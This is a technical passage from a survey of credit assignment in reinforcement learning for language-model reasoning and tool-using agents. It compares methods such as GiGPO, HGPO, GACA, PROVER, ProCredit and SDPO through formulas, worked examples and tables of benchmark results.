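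The ranking doesn't help when every response in a group fails, because all results are zero and only the judge's marks distinguish the tokens. If the judge flags 10% of them, dividing by the standard deviation gives those tokens an advantage of −3 and the others +0.33. The policy then learns to repeat steps in failed responses just because they contain no error. The same amplification gave tiny prediction rewards a large effect in the household simulation, although the signal here might be more useful.

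CAPO raised average mathematics accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.2% with GRPO to 34.8%, and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 21.6% to 23.7%. The Qwen comparison isn't a strong test of coarse credit, because GRPO produced no measurable improvement over that model's original 31.3%. The judges had 70 or 72 billion parameters, many times more than the models they helped train. But a large judge alone doesn't explain the gain, because when Xie and colleagues used a language model to judge only the final answers, GRPO did no better than with a simple answer checker.

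### Rewarding progress under another policy

A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) instead score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer. They measure this change under a separate policy $\mu$, called the prover, which takes over after the step. If the prover would succeed 30% of the time before the step and 55% after it, the step scores +0.25. Padding, such as a restatement that leaves the chance unchanged, scores zero.

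The multiplier for a step combines this progress with the policy's own expected result:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress, and $A^\mu$ is the advantage under the prover. If the prover were the policy itself, adding the second term would, on average, only multiply the policy gradient by $1+\alpha$, because $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ differ only by a baseline. A different prover can reward a step whose benefit the current policy can't yet realize, provided the prover suits the policy.

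Exact progress rewards are advantages under the prover, so they leave the best policy unchanged. In practice, Setlur and colleagues train a model, called a process advantage verifier, to predict these rewards. Their method improved accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over reinforcement learning from a learned outcome reward and needed five to six times fewer samples. Search that used the verifier to help choose among partial solutions was more than 8 points more accurate than search with an outcome reward model and used 1.5 to 5 times less computation. Training the verifier also requires continuations from the prover, which a full comparison of computation has to include.

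### What remains at equal compute

The theoretical results on total rewards suggest that coarse feedback need not require many more samples, but they hardly apply at the level of tokens. A rough calculation based on VinePPO's settings gives a better idea of how many samples fine credit can save. Suppose a response has eight steps that matter equally, and the policy succeeds half the time. The mean square of the multiplier is then 0.25 for whole-response credit and $0.25/8$, or 0.031, for exact step credit. The noise in the gradient is roughly proportional to this number, so exact step credit would match the precision of coarse credit with one eighth as many responses.

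Estimates from nine continuations add an error variance of 0.028, which reduces the saving to a factor of about four. The continuations amount to roughly 40 complete responses of text for every response the policy trains on. What this costs depends on how one counts:

| | Whole-response credit | Sampled step credit |
|---|---|---|
| Responses for the same precision | 4 | 1 |
| Text to generate, in responses | 4 | About 41 |
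| Time, relative to one response with PPO | 4 | 1.9 |

Sampled credit is about twice as efficient when measured by time, close to the factor of 1.5 that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured with the larger model, but about ten times less efficient when measured by generated text. The two measures differ because their experiments used short responses, which took much less time to generate than to train on. Generation takes a much larger share of the time in long reasoning. In the SPPO experiments, sampling several responses per problem was the main bottleneck in GRPO, and VinePPO samples far more.

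The calculation also favors coarse credit by assuming that all steps matter equally. When one early step decides the outcome, the saving approaches a factor of eight, which is still far less than the forty-fold increase in text. Sampling takes less compute with fewer boundaries, as in Segment Policy Optimization, or with trees in which every branch becomes training data.

VinePPO reports a time comparison only with PPO. GRPO trained on the same number of responses as VinePPO, although it could have generated and learned from more in the same time. CAPO gives its policy four critiques of each response from a much larger model, but doesn't give GRPO an equivalent budget when comparing the two.

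The comparison between TPPO and GRPO comes closest to separating the effect of finer credit from that of extra sampling. TPPO trained on the same number of responses per problem as GRPO and scored 6.2 and 7.4 percentage points higher. Its critic uses more memory and computation, so total compute wasn't equal, but PPO also had a critic and did slightly worse than GRPO. If other teams can reproduce these gains, a better-designed critic will be the least compute-intensive source of fine credit, even if it predicts the direction of a change correctly little more than half the time.

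## Credit for each turn in agents that use tools

When an agent uses tools, the end of a turn is a natural boundary for credit. The expected outcome often changes there, as it did for the search agent whose predicted values varied mostly between turns, and a simulator can save its state at that point. Zhang describes Turn-PPO, which computes PPO's advantages and probability ratios for complete turns. It was more stable than its PPO baselines and scored higher on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. (Tool calls made poor boundaries in the GEAR ablations, but those used mathematics problems.)

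The longer the interaction, the less a single result reveals about each turn. According to Zhang, attempts typically last 5 to 20 turns in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 50 to 100 in OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. As in the coin-flip example, if 100 turns are equally important, a learner needs about 100 times as many attempts to detect the effect of one turn as it would for a single decision. Zhang cautions that no such multiplier holds in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions correlate. RAGEN, a training study in the survey, found that agents with only a final reward could fall into an "echo trap" and keep repeating the same safe actions.

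### Comparing attempts that reach the same point

A learner could estimate the value of every turn by running continuations from it, as VinePPO does for reasoning steps, but each continuation would also have to run the environment. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, instead use the attempts the learner already has. Their method, GiGPO, samples eight attempts at the same task from the same starting point, as GRPO does. It then looks for turns at which the environment showed the agent exactly the same observation, and compares what followed. If $R_t$ is the discounted return from turn $t$ and $\mathcal G$ is the set of turns with the same observation, the step advantage is

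$$A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathcal G}(R)}{F}$$

where $F$ is either the standard deviation within $\mathcal G$ or 1. GiGPO adds $A^S_t$ to the ordinary GRPO advantage with equal weight.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. One agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. Another clicks "next page" and fails. If the purchase comes one turn after the right click and earns 1 point, a discount factor of 0.95 gives:

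| Choice on the results page | Return | Credit with $F = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong item, then back | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is correct, but the wrong click gets nearly as much credit as the right one. Both came before the same success, so only discounting makes their credit differ.

The method depends on observations recurring. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one turn. Early in training, more than a fifth contained ten or more turns, because the agent often went in circles. Later, most had six to eight, because the eight attempts followed similar routes. Such groups may provide little contrast if every attempt takes the same action after the same observation.

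With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a higher success rate than GRPO on both ALFWorld (86.7% versus 72.8%) and WebShop (65.0% versus 56.8%). Grouping and comparing the turns took about half a second of a six-minute iteration. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to find in more complex environments. Even a changed timestamp in a tool's reply would prevent a match. If no observation recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

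### When equal observations hide different histories

Two agents can reach the same kitchen counter after very different attempts. Suppose the first has already found the object it needs and has an 80% chance of success, while the second has wasted its time and has a 20% chance. The first then takes a useless action, which leaves its chance at 80%, and the second takes a good action, which raises its chance to 30%. The group's average chance of success is now 55%, so the useless action gets an average credit of +0.25 and the good one gets −0.25, even though their true advantages are 0 and +0.1.

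He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, call this problem context inconsistency. Their agents see the current observation and a memory of the last $K$ turns, so two turns with the same observation can have different prompts. Using groups whose histories also matched as the reference, they found clear errors in GiGPO's step credit and larger ones in trajectory credit.

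These errors bias the credit for individual actions, but they don't necessarily bias the policy gradient. The first agent in the kitchen would get the same extra credit for any action it took there, and credit that doesn't depend on the action cancels out of the gradient on average, so the errors mostly add noise. The cancellation isn't exact, because GiGPO can divide by the group's standard deviation and because an agent that returns to the same place contributes several related returns to one group.

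Turns with the same history are too rare to solve this by comparing only those turns. With a memory of four turns, only 19% of turns in ALFWorld and 9% in WebShop shared their full history with another turn. Training on those turns alone failed when He and colleagues tried it.

Their method, HGPO, therefore places each turn in several nested groups. The largest contains all turns with the same current observation, the next only those that also share the previous observation, and so on up to $K$ previous observations. HGPO computes an advantage in each group and averages them, giving more weight to groups with longer shared histories. For $K = 2$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Turns in the smaller groups have more similar histories, but the advantages computed there are noisier because there are fewer turns to compare.

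He and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of this average, but it assumes the errors in the groups are uncorrelated. That is implausible, because the groups are nested and each includes the turn's own return. Averaging them therefore reduces the noise less than the formula implies.

| Success rate, 1.5-billion-parameter model | GiGPO | HGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, memory of two turns | 90.2% | 92.8% |
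| ALFWorld, memory of four turns | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| WebShop, memory of two turns | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| WebShop, memory of four turns | 73.2% | 78.1% |

On ALFWorld, giving GiGPO a longer memory helped slightly more than switching to HGPO. HGPO's advantage nearly disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model, averaging 0.7 points with the short memory and 0.1 with the long one. He et al. attribute this to the larger model taking fewer redundant steps, which leaves less error to correct.

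### Choosing the mixture for each turn

GiGPO adds episode credit (the same for the whole attempt) and step credit in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method, GACA, that changes the proportions from turn to turn. It uses two advantages:

$$A^E_t = \frac{R(\tau) - p_t - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}, \qquad A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \mu_{\mathcal G}}{\sigma_{\mathcal G}}$$

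Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the attempt, and $p_t$ is a penalty of 0.1 if the agent's action at turn $t$ was invalid. The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ are calculated over all turns of the eight attempts for episode credit, and over the turns with the same observation for step credit. If an observation occurs only once, GACA compares that turn's return with the returns of all turns in the task. On WebShop, GACA doesn't divide by the standard deviations.

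The mixture depends on how surprising the agent's response was. GACA measures this as the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, $H_t$, and divides it by the average over the attempt, $\bar H$. The weight on step credit and the final advantage are

$$w_t = \min\left(0.5 + 0.25\,\frac{H_t}{\bar H},\; 1\right), \qquad A_t = (1-w_t)\,A^E_t + w_t\,A^S_t$$

For a response of average surprise, step credit gets a weight of 0.75 and episode credit gets the rest. A response at least twice as surprising as average uses step credit alone. A good turn in a failed attempt might have an episode advantage of −1 and a step advantage of +1. Its final advantage would be +0.2 at a step weight of 0.6, and +0.8 at 0.9. The learner already has the log-probabilities, so these calculations take only 0.09 seconds per iteration.

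**Why variation in action values favors fine credit.** The argument for adapting the mixture starts from a simple model of the errors. Let $Y$ be an action's true advantage, scaled so that its average square over all turns is 1. Episode credit $E$ shrinks it by a factor and adds noise, while step credit $S$ only adds noise:

$$E = (1-\eta)\,Y + \xi_E, \qquad S = Y + \xi_S$$

The noise terms are uncorrelated with $Y$. They have mean squares $v_E$ and $v_S$, and the average of their product is $\chi$. Let $C$ be the variance of the expected return across the actions the policy might take in this state, on the same scale as $Y^2$. The mean squared error of a mixture with weight $w$ on step credit is then

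$$(1-w)^2(\eta^2 C + v_E) + 2w(1-w)\,\chi + w^2 v_S$$

and the weight that minimizes it is

$$w^* = \frac{\eta^2 C + v_E - \chi}{\eta^2 C + v_E + v_S - 2\chi}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. If $\eta = 1$, $v_E = v_S = 1$ and $\chi = 0.5$, the best weight is 0.5 when all actions are equally good ($C = 0$), 0.75 when $C = 1$ and 0.875 when $C = 3$. The more the choice of action matters, the more it costs to use a signal that doesn't distinguish between actions. This holds whenever $v_S > \chi$ and $\eta > 0$, provided the noise stays the same as $C$ changes.

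The shrinkage is the model's weak point. Without discounting or normalization, the average episode credit for an action is its full advantage plus an amount that is the same for every action in that state, so $\eta$ is zero and $C$ drops out of the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation of the attempts' returns shrinks an action's effect, but GACA normalizes step credit as well.

GACA also doesn't measure $C$ and uses surprise instead. The paper proves a link between the two under certain conditions. High expected surprise implies that the policy might have taken a different action, unless the surprise comes only from the many ways to word the same action. Different actions imply a large $C$ only if their expected returns differ.

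A test on the trained model supported only the first part of this argument. In each of 32 tasks, it compared a more surprising turn with a less surprising one from the same attempt. Two newly sampled responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turns and 10.4% at the others. But the estimated variation in action values was lower at the more surprising turns (0.17 against 0.25), and the uncertainty was too wide to tell which group had more variation. At 47 of the 64 turns, all eight responses sampled for this measurement led to the same action, so the test had little power.

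**How much the adaptation helped.** The ablations trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Weight on step credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode credit alone) | 85.94% |
| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (step credit alone) | 84.60% |
| Adaptive | 96.88% |
| Adaptive weights, shuffled within each attempt | 88.54% |

Neither kind of credit did well alone, and every mixture with a constant weight beat both. The adaptive weights scored 3.8 points higher than the best constant weight. Shuffling them removed the gain, which suggests that the gain depends on which turns get more step credit.

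However, the shuffled weights also did 3.9 points worse than a constant weight of 0.75, which is almost exactly their average. Most weights were between 0.62 and 0.90, so this is a large loss for a small perturbation. Part of the loss may come from differences between training runs. The paper reports one trained model for each backbone (the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions), and its standard deviations cover only repeated evaluations of that model. Those evaluations can also vary widely. After 150 updates, three evaluations of the smaller model gave 89.1%, 89.8% and 97.7%.

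Experiments with HGPO also produced different results on whether episode credit is needed. With a memory of two turns, agents that He and colleagues trained using only GiGPO's step credit reached 90.9% success on ALFWorld, and adding episode credit to HGPO lowered its success from 92.8% to 88.2%. On WebShop, the same addition raised HGPO's success from 71.5% to 76.8%.

GACA has the highest reported scores in its comparison. Its smaller model scored 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop, and its larger model scored 98.2% and 83.6%. The scores for GRPO, GiGPO and HGPO come from other papers, which used different training lengths. On ALFWorld, GACA's smaller model trained for 300 updates, while HGPO trained for 160. GACA's score is also the best from evaluations made every five updates. After 150 updates, it scored 92.2%, close to HGPO's 92.8% with the same memory length.

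### Checking only the turns that seem decisive

GiGPO has to wait for attempts to meet by chance. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, run new continuations instead, but only around one short segment that a language model has picked out as likely to be decisive. Their method, PROVER, works as follows:

1. It selects tasks on which one, two or three of eight attempts succeeded, and takes the shortest successful attempt.
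2. A language model compares this attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of at most four turns that solved or avoided a common problem.
3. The simulator restores the states just before and just after the segment, and the current policy completes the task eight times from each.
4. If the success rate is higher after the segment, PROVER adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token in it.

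Suppose two of the eight original attempts succeeded. Without dividing by the standard deviation, each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75. If the policy then succeeds in two of eight continuations from before the segment and six of eight from after it, the tokens in the segment get $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$. All other tokens in the attempt keep 0.75.

The measured difference is an unbiased estimate of a segment's advantage, but the bonus isn't, because PROVER discards negative differences. A segment that leaves the chance of success at 50% still gets a bonus 40% of the time, and the average bonus is 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the complete update isn't an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

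They trained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, where an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The table gives average success rates over the three:

| Method | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many additional attempts as PROVER has continuations | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Segment Policy Optimization, successful attempts cut into thirds | 50.4% | 60.6% |
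| CriticSearch, a language model labels each turn | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER with random segments | – | 59.7% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The additional attempts didn't help GRPO, so PROVER's gain doesn't come simply from more sampling. The gain also depended on which segments were chosen, since random segments did no better than GRPO. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the proposed segments had a positive measured effect, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. A stronger judge didn't always help, as GPT-5.4-mini led to better policies than the full GPT-5.4 on all three tasks.

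GiGPO did much worse here than in its original experiments. With the larger model, it beat GRPO by 3 points on ALFWorld but lost by 5 on WebShop. GRPO already scored 93.8% on ALFWorld, which left little room for improvement. As with GACA, the reported deviations come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much separate training runs would differ.

For the larger model, PROVER generated 2% to 17% more tokens per update than GRPO, depending on the task, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents. Each update took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA, where the time rose from 1.39 to 2.25 minutes.

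### What a log can't reveal about a turn

PROVER can compare the states before and after a segment because its environments are simulators that can return to an earlier state. Zhang examines what happens when that isn't possible. The credit for a turn $a$ is a comparison with some reference $a'$, starting from the same state $z$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid z\big]$$

If the reference is what the current policy would have done, $\Delta$ is the advantage. $\Delta$ has a different value if the reference is "do nothing" or if another policy finishes the task. Zhang shows that a learner can estimate $\Delta$ without bias if it restores the full state, tries both actions and continues by the same rules each time. The full state includes everything that affects the result, such as files, databases and login sessions as well as the text of the conversation.

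Without restoration, even the sign of $\Delta$ can be impossible to determine. Suppose a coding agent relies on a package index that is fresh or stale with equal probability, and can either use it as it is or rebuild it. The agent can tell which it is, but the log doesn't record this. The agent uses a fresh index, rebuilds a stale one and succeeds every time. Two explanations fit the log equally well:

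| What is true of the index | Success if the agent always rebuilt it | Success if the agent never rebuilt it | Credit for rebuilding instead of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stale index causes failure, and rebuilding is always safe | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |
| A stale index is harmless, and rebuilding a fresh one causes failure | 50% | 100% | −0.5 |

A million more log entries like these would not answer the question, because the agent never rebuilds a fresh index or uses a stale one in the log. A learner that restored both states and tried the missing action in each would soon have the answer.

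This example works because the agent's choice depended on something missing from the log. A language model's choice normally depends only on its prompt and on random sampling. If the learner records the complete prompt and compares only turns where it was identical, chance alone decides which action each attempt took, as in a randomized trial. The comparison then gives the right average over the hidden states if each action has some chance of occurring. When the agent has a memory, GiGPO doesn't match the complete prompt, because it ignores the memory, which affects both the choice and the outcome. HGPO's smallest groups come closer to a complete match, but they match earlier observations and not the earlier actions that are also in the prompt.

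A higher success rate after training therefore doesn't prove that a method found the turns that mattered. GiGPO can assign the wrong credit to both agents at the kitchen counter and still improve the policy, because much of the error cancels in the gradient. But a developer who wants to know which turn caused a failure needs the credit for that turn to be correct. The labels in CriticSearch are a language model's judgments, and Zhang treats such judgments as predictions until someone checks them against real continuations. PROVER does this check, but its result applies to the segment as a whole and to the current policy.

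The check is harder outside a simulator. Web pages change, services limit repeated requests, and users don't answer the same question the same way twice. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical continuations several times to measure how much their results differ. If success rates differ by 20 points between restarts from the same point, a measured credit of 0.1 is not evidence that the turn helped.

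## Does the best granularity depend on how good the policy is?

PROVER looks for decisive segments only in tasks that the policy solves in one, two or three of eight attempts. Its use of fine credit therefore depends on the policy's competence, meaning its success rate on the task at hand. Competence could affect the best granularity in several ways:

- A weak policy needs fine credit because it rarely succeeds. Nearly all its final scores are zero, so it can learn only from signs of partial progress.
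- A strong policy needs fine credit because few of its decisions still matter. If one slip ruins an attempt of 60 turns, whole-attempt credit also blames the 59 good turns.
- Competence matters only through the quality of the credit estimates. A learner should divide credit as finely as its estimates allow, whatever its success rate.

Ahmadian and colleagues argued, by contrast, that a policy already strong from pretraining can do without the critic that a randomly initialized one needs.

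### Groups in which every attempt gets the same score

GRPO learns from a group only if some attempts do better than others. With a success rate of $p$ and no reward except for success, the chance that eight attempts have mixed outcomes is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Groups with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the size of GRPO's gradient scales with the standard deviation of the rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. It is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1% or 99%.

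Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the version that does. With the division, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 if one of eight attempts succeeds and 8 if four succeed. Without it, they add up to 1.75 and 4. The division partly offsets the weaker signal in lopsided groups, but it can't help when all the rewards are equal.

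The figures are the same for 1% and 99%, so they seem to favor fine credit for both weak and strong policies, unless the learner estimates fine credit from the policy's own successes. In that case, fine credit shrinks too. As shown earlier, the squared advantages of an attempt's segments add up to $p(1-p)$ on average, however many segments there are. At 1% or 99%, this sum is about a twenty-fifth of its value at 50%. The noise in sampled values shrinks by the same factor, as long as the advantage is spread over the attempt in the same way. The success rate then cancels out of the comparison between coarse and fine credit.

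A theorem in *ForkGRPO* seems to contradict this, but it assumes the worst possible noise. The theorem gives a number of continuations per boundary above which separate estimates for each segment are more accurate than any single shared credit. With four segments and a reward of 0 or 1, that number is 11 at a success rate of 50% but 270 at 1% or 99%. The actual noise at those extremes is far smaller than the theorem assumes. With the actual noise and an evenly spread advantage, six continuations are enough at any success rate.

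Competence can still matter if a strong policy's failures come from fewer decisions than a weak policy's, which would make the spread less even. It can also matter if the credit comes from a source other than the policy's own successes.

### ProCredit: progress that a program can check

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use such a source. Their main environment is AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which a set of small programs, the acceptance checks, decides whether the agent has completed a task. Normally these checks run once, at the end. ProCredit reruns them after every turn during training. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn $t$, the turn's reward is

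$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad c = 0.5$$

The method leaves out checks that already pass at the start, so progress begins at zero. With $R$ for the final result (0 or 1), an attempt's score $S$ and its return from turn $t$ onward are

$$S = R + c\,\Phi_T, \qquad G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

The credit for a turn is the normalized score of the attempt plus the turn's centered return:

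$$A_t = \frac{S - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)} + \big(G_t - \mathrm{mean}(G)\big)$$

The means and the standard deviation cover all attempts at the task, and the mean of $G$ covers all their turns.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, named Gym and Work. One agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Another does everything except switch off Work. A third succeeds. GRPO would give both failed attempts an advantage of −0.58. ProCredit gives both turns of the idle attempt −1.44 and divides the credit in the other failed attempt as follows:

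| Turn | Checks passed | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 of 3 | −0.69 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | −0.69 |
| Switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | −0.85 |
| Declare the task complete | 2 of 3 | −1.02 |

The premature declaration gets the most blame, as it should. But switching off Gym gets less credit than reading the list, because each turn's credit includes all the progress made in later turns as well as its own. A turn's own progress is its credit minus the next turn's credit.

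Unlike in potential-based shaping, the agent keeps its progress points when the attempt ends. If it lost them, all failed attempts would again have the same score. A success still scores at least one point more than any failure. But if the policy can't learn to solve a task every time, maximizing the score can mean giving up some chance of success for more partial completion.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks, with three runs per method and size. They then tested the models on 168 similar tasks (test-normal) and 417 tasks that include unfamiliar apps (test-challenge). The table shows the percentage of test-normal tasks completed:

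| Method | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, final result only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Progress added to the attempt's score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Progress credited to turns | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Progress spread over the tokens of each turn | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |

Adding progress to the score of the whole attempt made little difference, so most of the gain came from crediting progress to individual turns. Spreading a turn's reward over its tokens lowered the result by 8.3 points for the smallest model, 3.6 for the middle one and 0.2 for the largest. The token version gives later tokens in a turn less of that turn's reward, without any additional information about which tokens mattered, so these results don't show what accurate token credit would achieve.

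The gain from turn credit seems to shrink as models grow, but the pattern depends on the comparison:

| Gain from turn credit, in percentage points | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the same reward per attempt, test-normal | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Over the same reward per attempt, test-challenge | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Over GRPO, test-normal | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Over GRPO, test-challenge | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

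The first two rows isolate the effect of granularity best, because both methods give an attempt the same total reward. In these rows, the gain falls steadily on test-normal but not on test-challenge. Even on test-normal, the difference between the gains of 6.1 and 2.2 points is only about 1.5 times its standard error. In a second environment, ToolSandbox, turn credit beat GRPO by 3.5, 3.6 and 2.4 points, but the test had only 21 tasks.

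Ma and colleagues attribute the narrowing to larger models failing less often, which leaves less missing information for progress to supply. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts still differed in progress in 54.9% of cases for the smallest model and 38.6% for the middle one. This fits the idea that weak policies need fine credit most.

Model size is only a rough proxy for competence, though. The two smaller models started at almost the same success rate, 17.8% and 19.5%, yet the gain over using a single reward per attempt was nearly twice as large for the smaller of the two. Size also affects how well a model uses long contexts and how quickly it learns.

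ProCredit doesn't discount later rewards. When Ma and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.95, completion on test-normal fell by about 3, 10 and 13 points, with the largest drop for the largest model. If all eight attempts succeed, their scores are equal, so only the turn credit distinguishes them, and discounting makes that credit favor short attempts. The shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups with discounting, compared with 5% to 16% when they recalculated the same attempts without it.

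The models learned to take fewer turns and failed more often on the harder tasks, which need more steps. Discounting only in groups where every attempt succeeded lowered the mid-sized model's result from 78.2% to 73.6% but left the smallest model's almost unchanged. Wang's prediction rewards had a similar effect on household agents in groups where every attempt failed. When all attempts in a group have the same final result, even a small flaw in the fine credit can determine what the policy learns, whether the policy is strong or weak.

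### Credit from a model's own hindsight

ProCredit's checks are equally accurate for every model. In self-distillation, by contrast, the credit comes from the model in training, so its quality can improve with the model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method of this kind called SDPO. The model writes a response $y$ to a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. The same model then reads the response again with the feedback in its prompt. The credit for token $y_t$ is

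$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

SDPO gives a token negative credit if the feedback makes the model less likely to write it. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most tokens get almost no credit or blame, and the negative values mark the mistake. SDPO computes credit for every token the model might have written at each position, not just the one it chose. This requires a second pass over the existing response, but no additional responses. GEAR also uses the model as its own teacher, but only to adjust GRPO's advantages slightly.

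On programming problems with error messages as feedback, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many responses. Hübotter and colleagues report that the gains grow with model size, and they suggest that stronger models are better at learning from text in their prompt. On test-normal, by contrast, larger models gained less from turn credit. The difference makes sense if competence matters because it affects how good the estimates are. A larger model can judge its own mistakes better, but it doesn't make AppWorld's checks more accurate.

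SDPO can also help when the policy almost never succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on programming problems that the policy had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. When they trained the policy on the error messages from a single problem, it found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. GRPO can't start learning on such a problem until one attempt succeeds.

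They also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use without error messages, where the only feedback was a correct answer from the same group. On average, SDPO reached 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Biology was the subject in which both models started out weakest, and there the order changed during training:

| Best biology accuracy so far | After 1 hour | After 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 35.1% | 59.9% |
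| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| Olmo3-7B, GRPO | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| Olmo3-7B, SDPO | 48.0% | 52.8% |

The evidence is mixed on whether to start with fine credit and switch to coarse credit once the policy improves. In materials science, the Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, with GRPO ahead after one hour (74.3% to 72.1%) and SDPO ahead after five (78.4% to 77.1%). In chemistry, SDPO led throughout with both models. The methods also differed in how many updates they made per batch, so granularity may not explain any of these differences.

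Liu and colleagues found that the size of SDPO's token credit hardly depends on how often the policy answers a question correctly. They multiplied each question's loss by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the current group, and then rescaled these weights within the batch. This raised average accuracy over five tasks by 3.2 percentage points for the Qwen model and 1.8 for the Olmo model. With the Qwen model, updating the question weights at every step also worked better than estimating them once before training.

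The weight is zero when all answers are right or all are wrong, so the method discards fine credit in the same groups where GRPO gives no credit. In these tasks, a group with no correct answer has no solution for the model to learn from, so the weighting mainly reduces training on questions the model already answers correctly almost every time. The success rate affects how much the model learns from a question but doesn't change the granularity of the credit.

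### A prover that suits the policy

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate policy, called the prover. They require that the prover's chance of success differ between the policy's possible steps, and that it not rank those steps too differently from the policy's own results. A very weak prover fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so neither can be used to assign credit.

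One kind of prover is the policy itself with $K$ tries. If the policy has a chance $q$ of finishing correctly from some point, this prover's chance is $1-(1-q)^K$. The ranking of the steps stays the same, but the size of the credit changes:

| Policy's chance before and after a good step | Credit with 1 try | With 4 tries | With 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
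| 90% and 95% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 32 tries, the prover makes a weak policy's small progress easy to see, but it almost completely hides a better policy's progress. A developer who trains a policy from a 1% success rate to 90% would have to weaken the prover along the way, but could keep the steps the same size. So the best way to measure progress can depend on how good the policy is even if the best granularity doesn't.

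### What wrongly credited segments reveal

If strong policies fail because of a few slips, their failed attempts should contain many good segments. The segment measurements in *ForkGRPO* seem to show this. In the first ten training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, whole-attempt credit had the wrong sign for a much larger share of the segments in failed attempts than in successful ones.

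But noise can produce the same asymmetry, because each estimate is the average of only eight continuations. If the true chance of success is 50% both before and after a segment, the measured change is still positive 40% of the time, compared with 7% if the true chance is 99%. Failed attempts come more often from problems with a middling chance of success, where estimates vary most, while successful attempts come mostly from problems that the policy nearly always solves, where estimates vary little.

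The paper also checked its estimates against averages of 32 continuations. The measured change had the same sign in 92.3% of cases with eight continuations and in 74.4% with two. However, the eight were among the 32, so the agreement looks better than it would with new samples.

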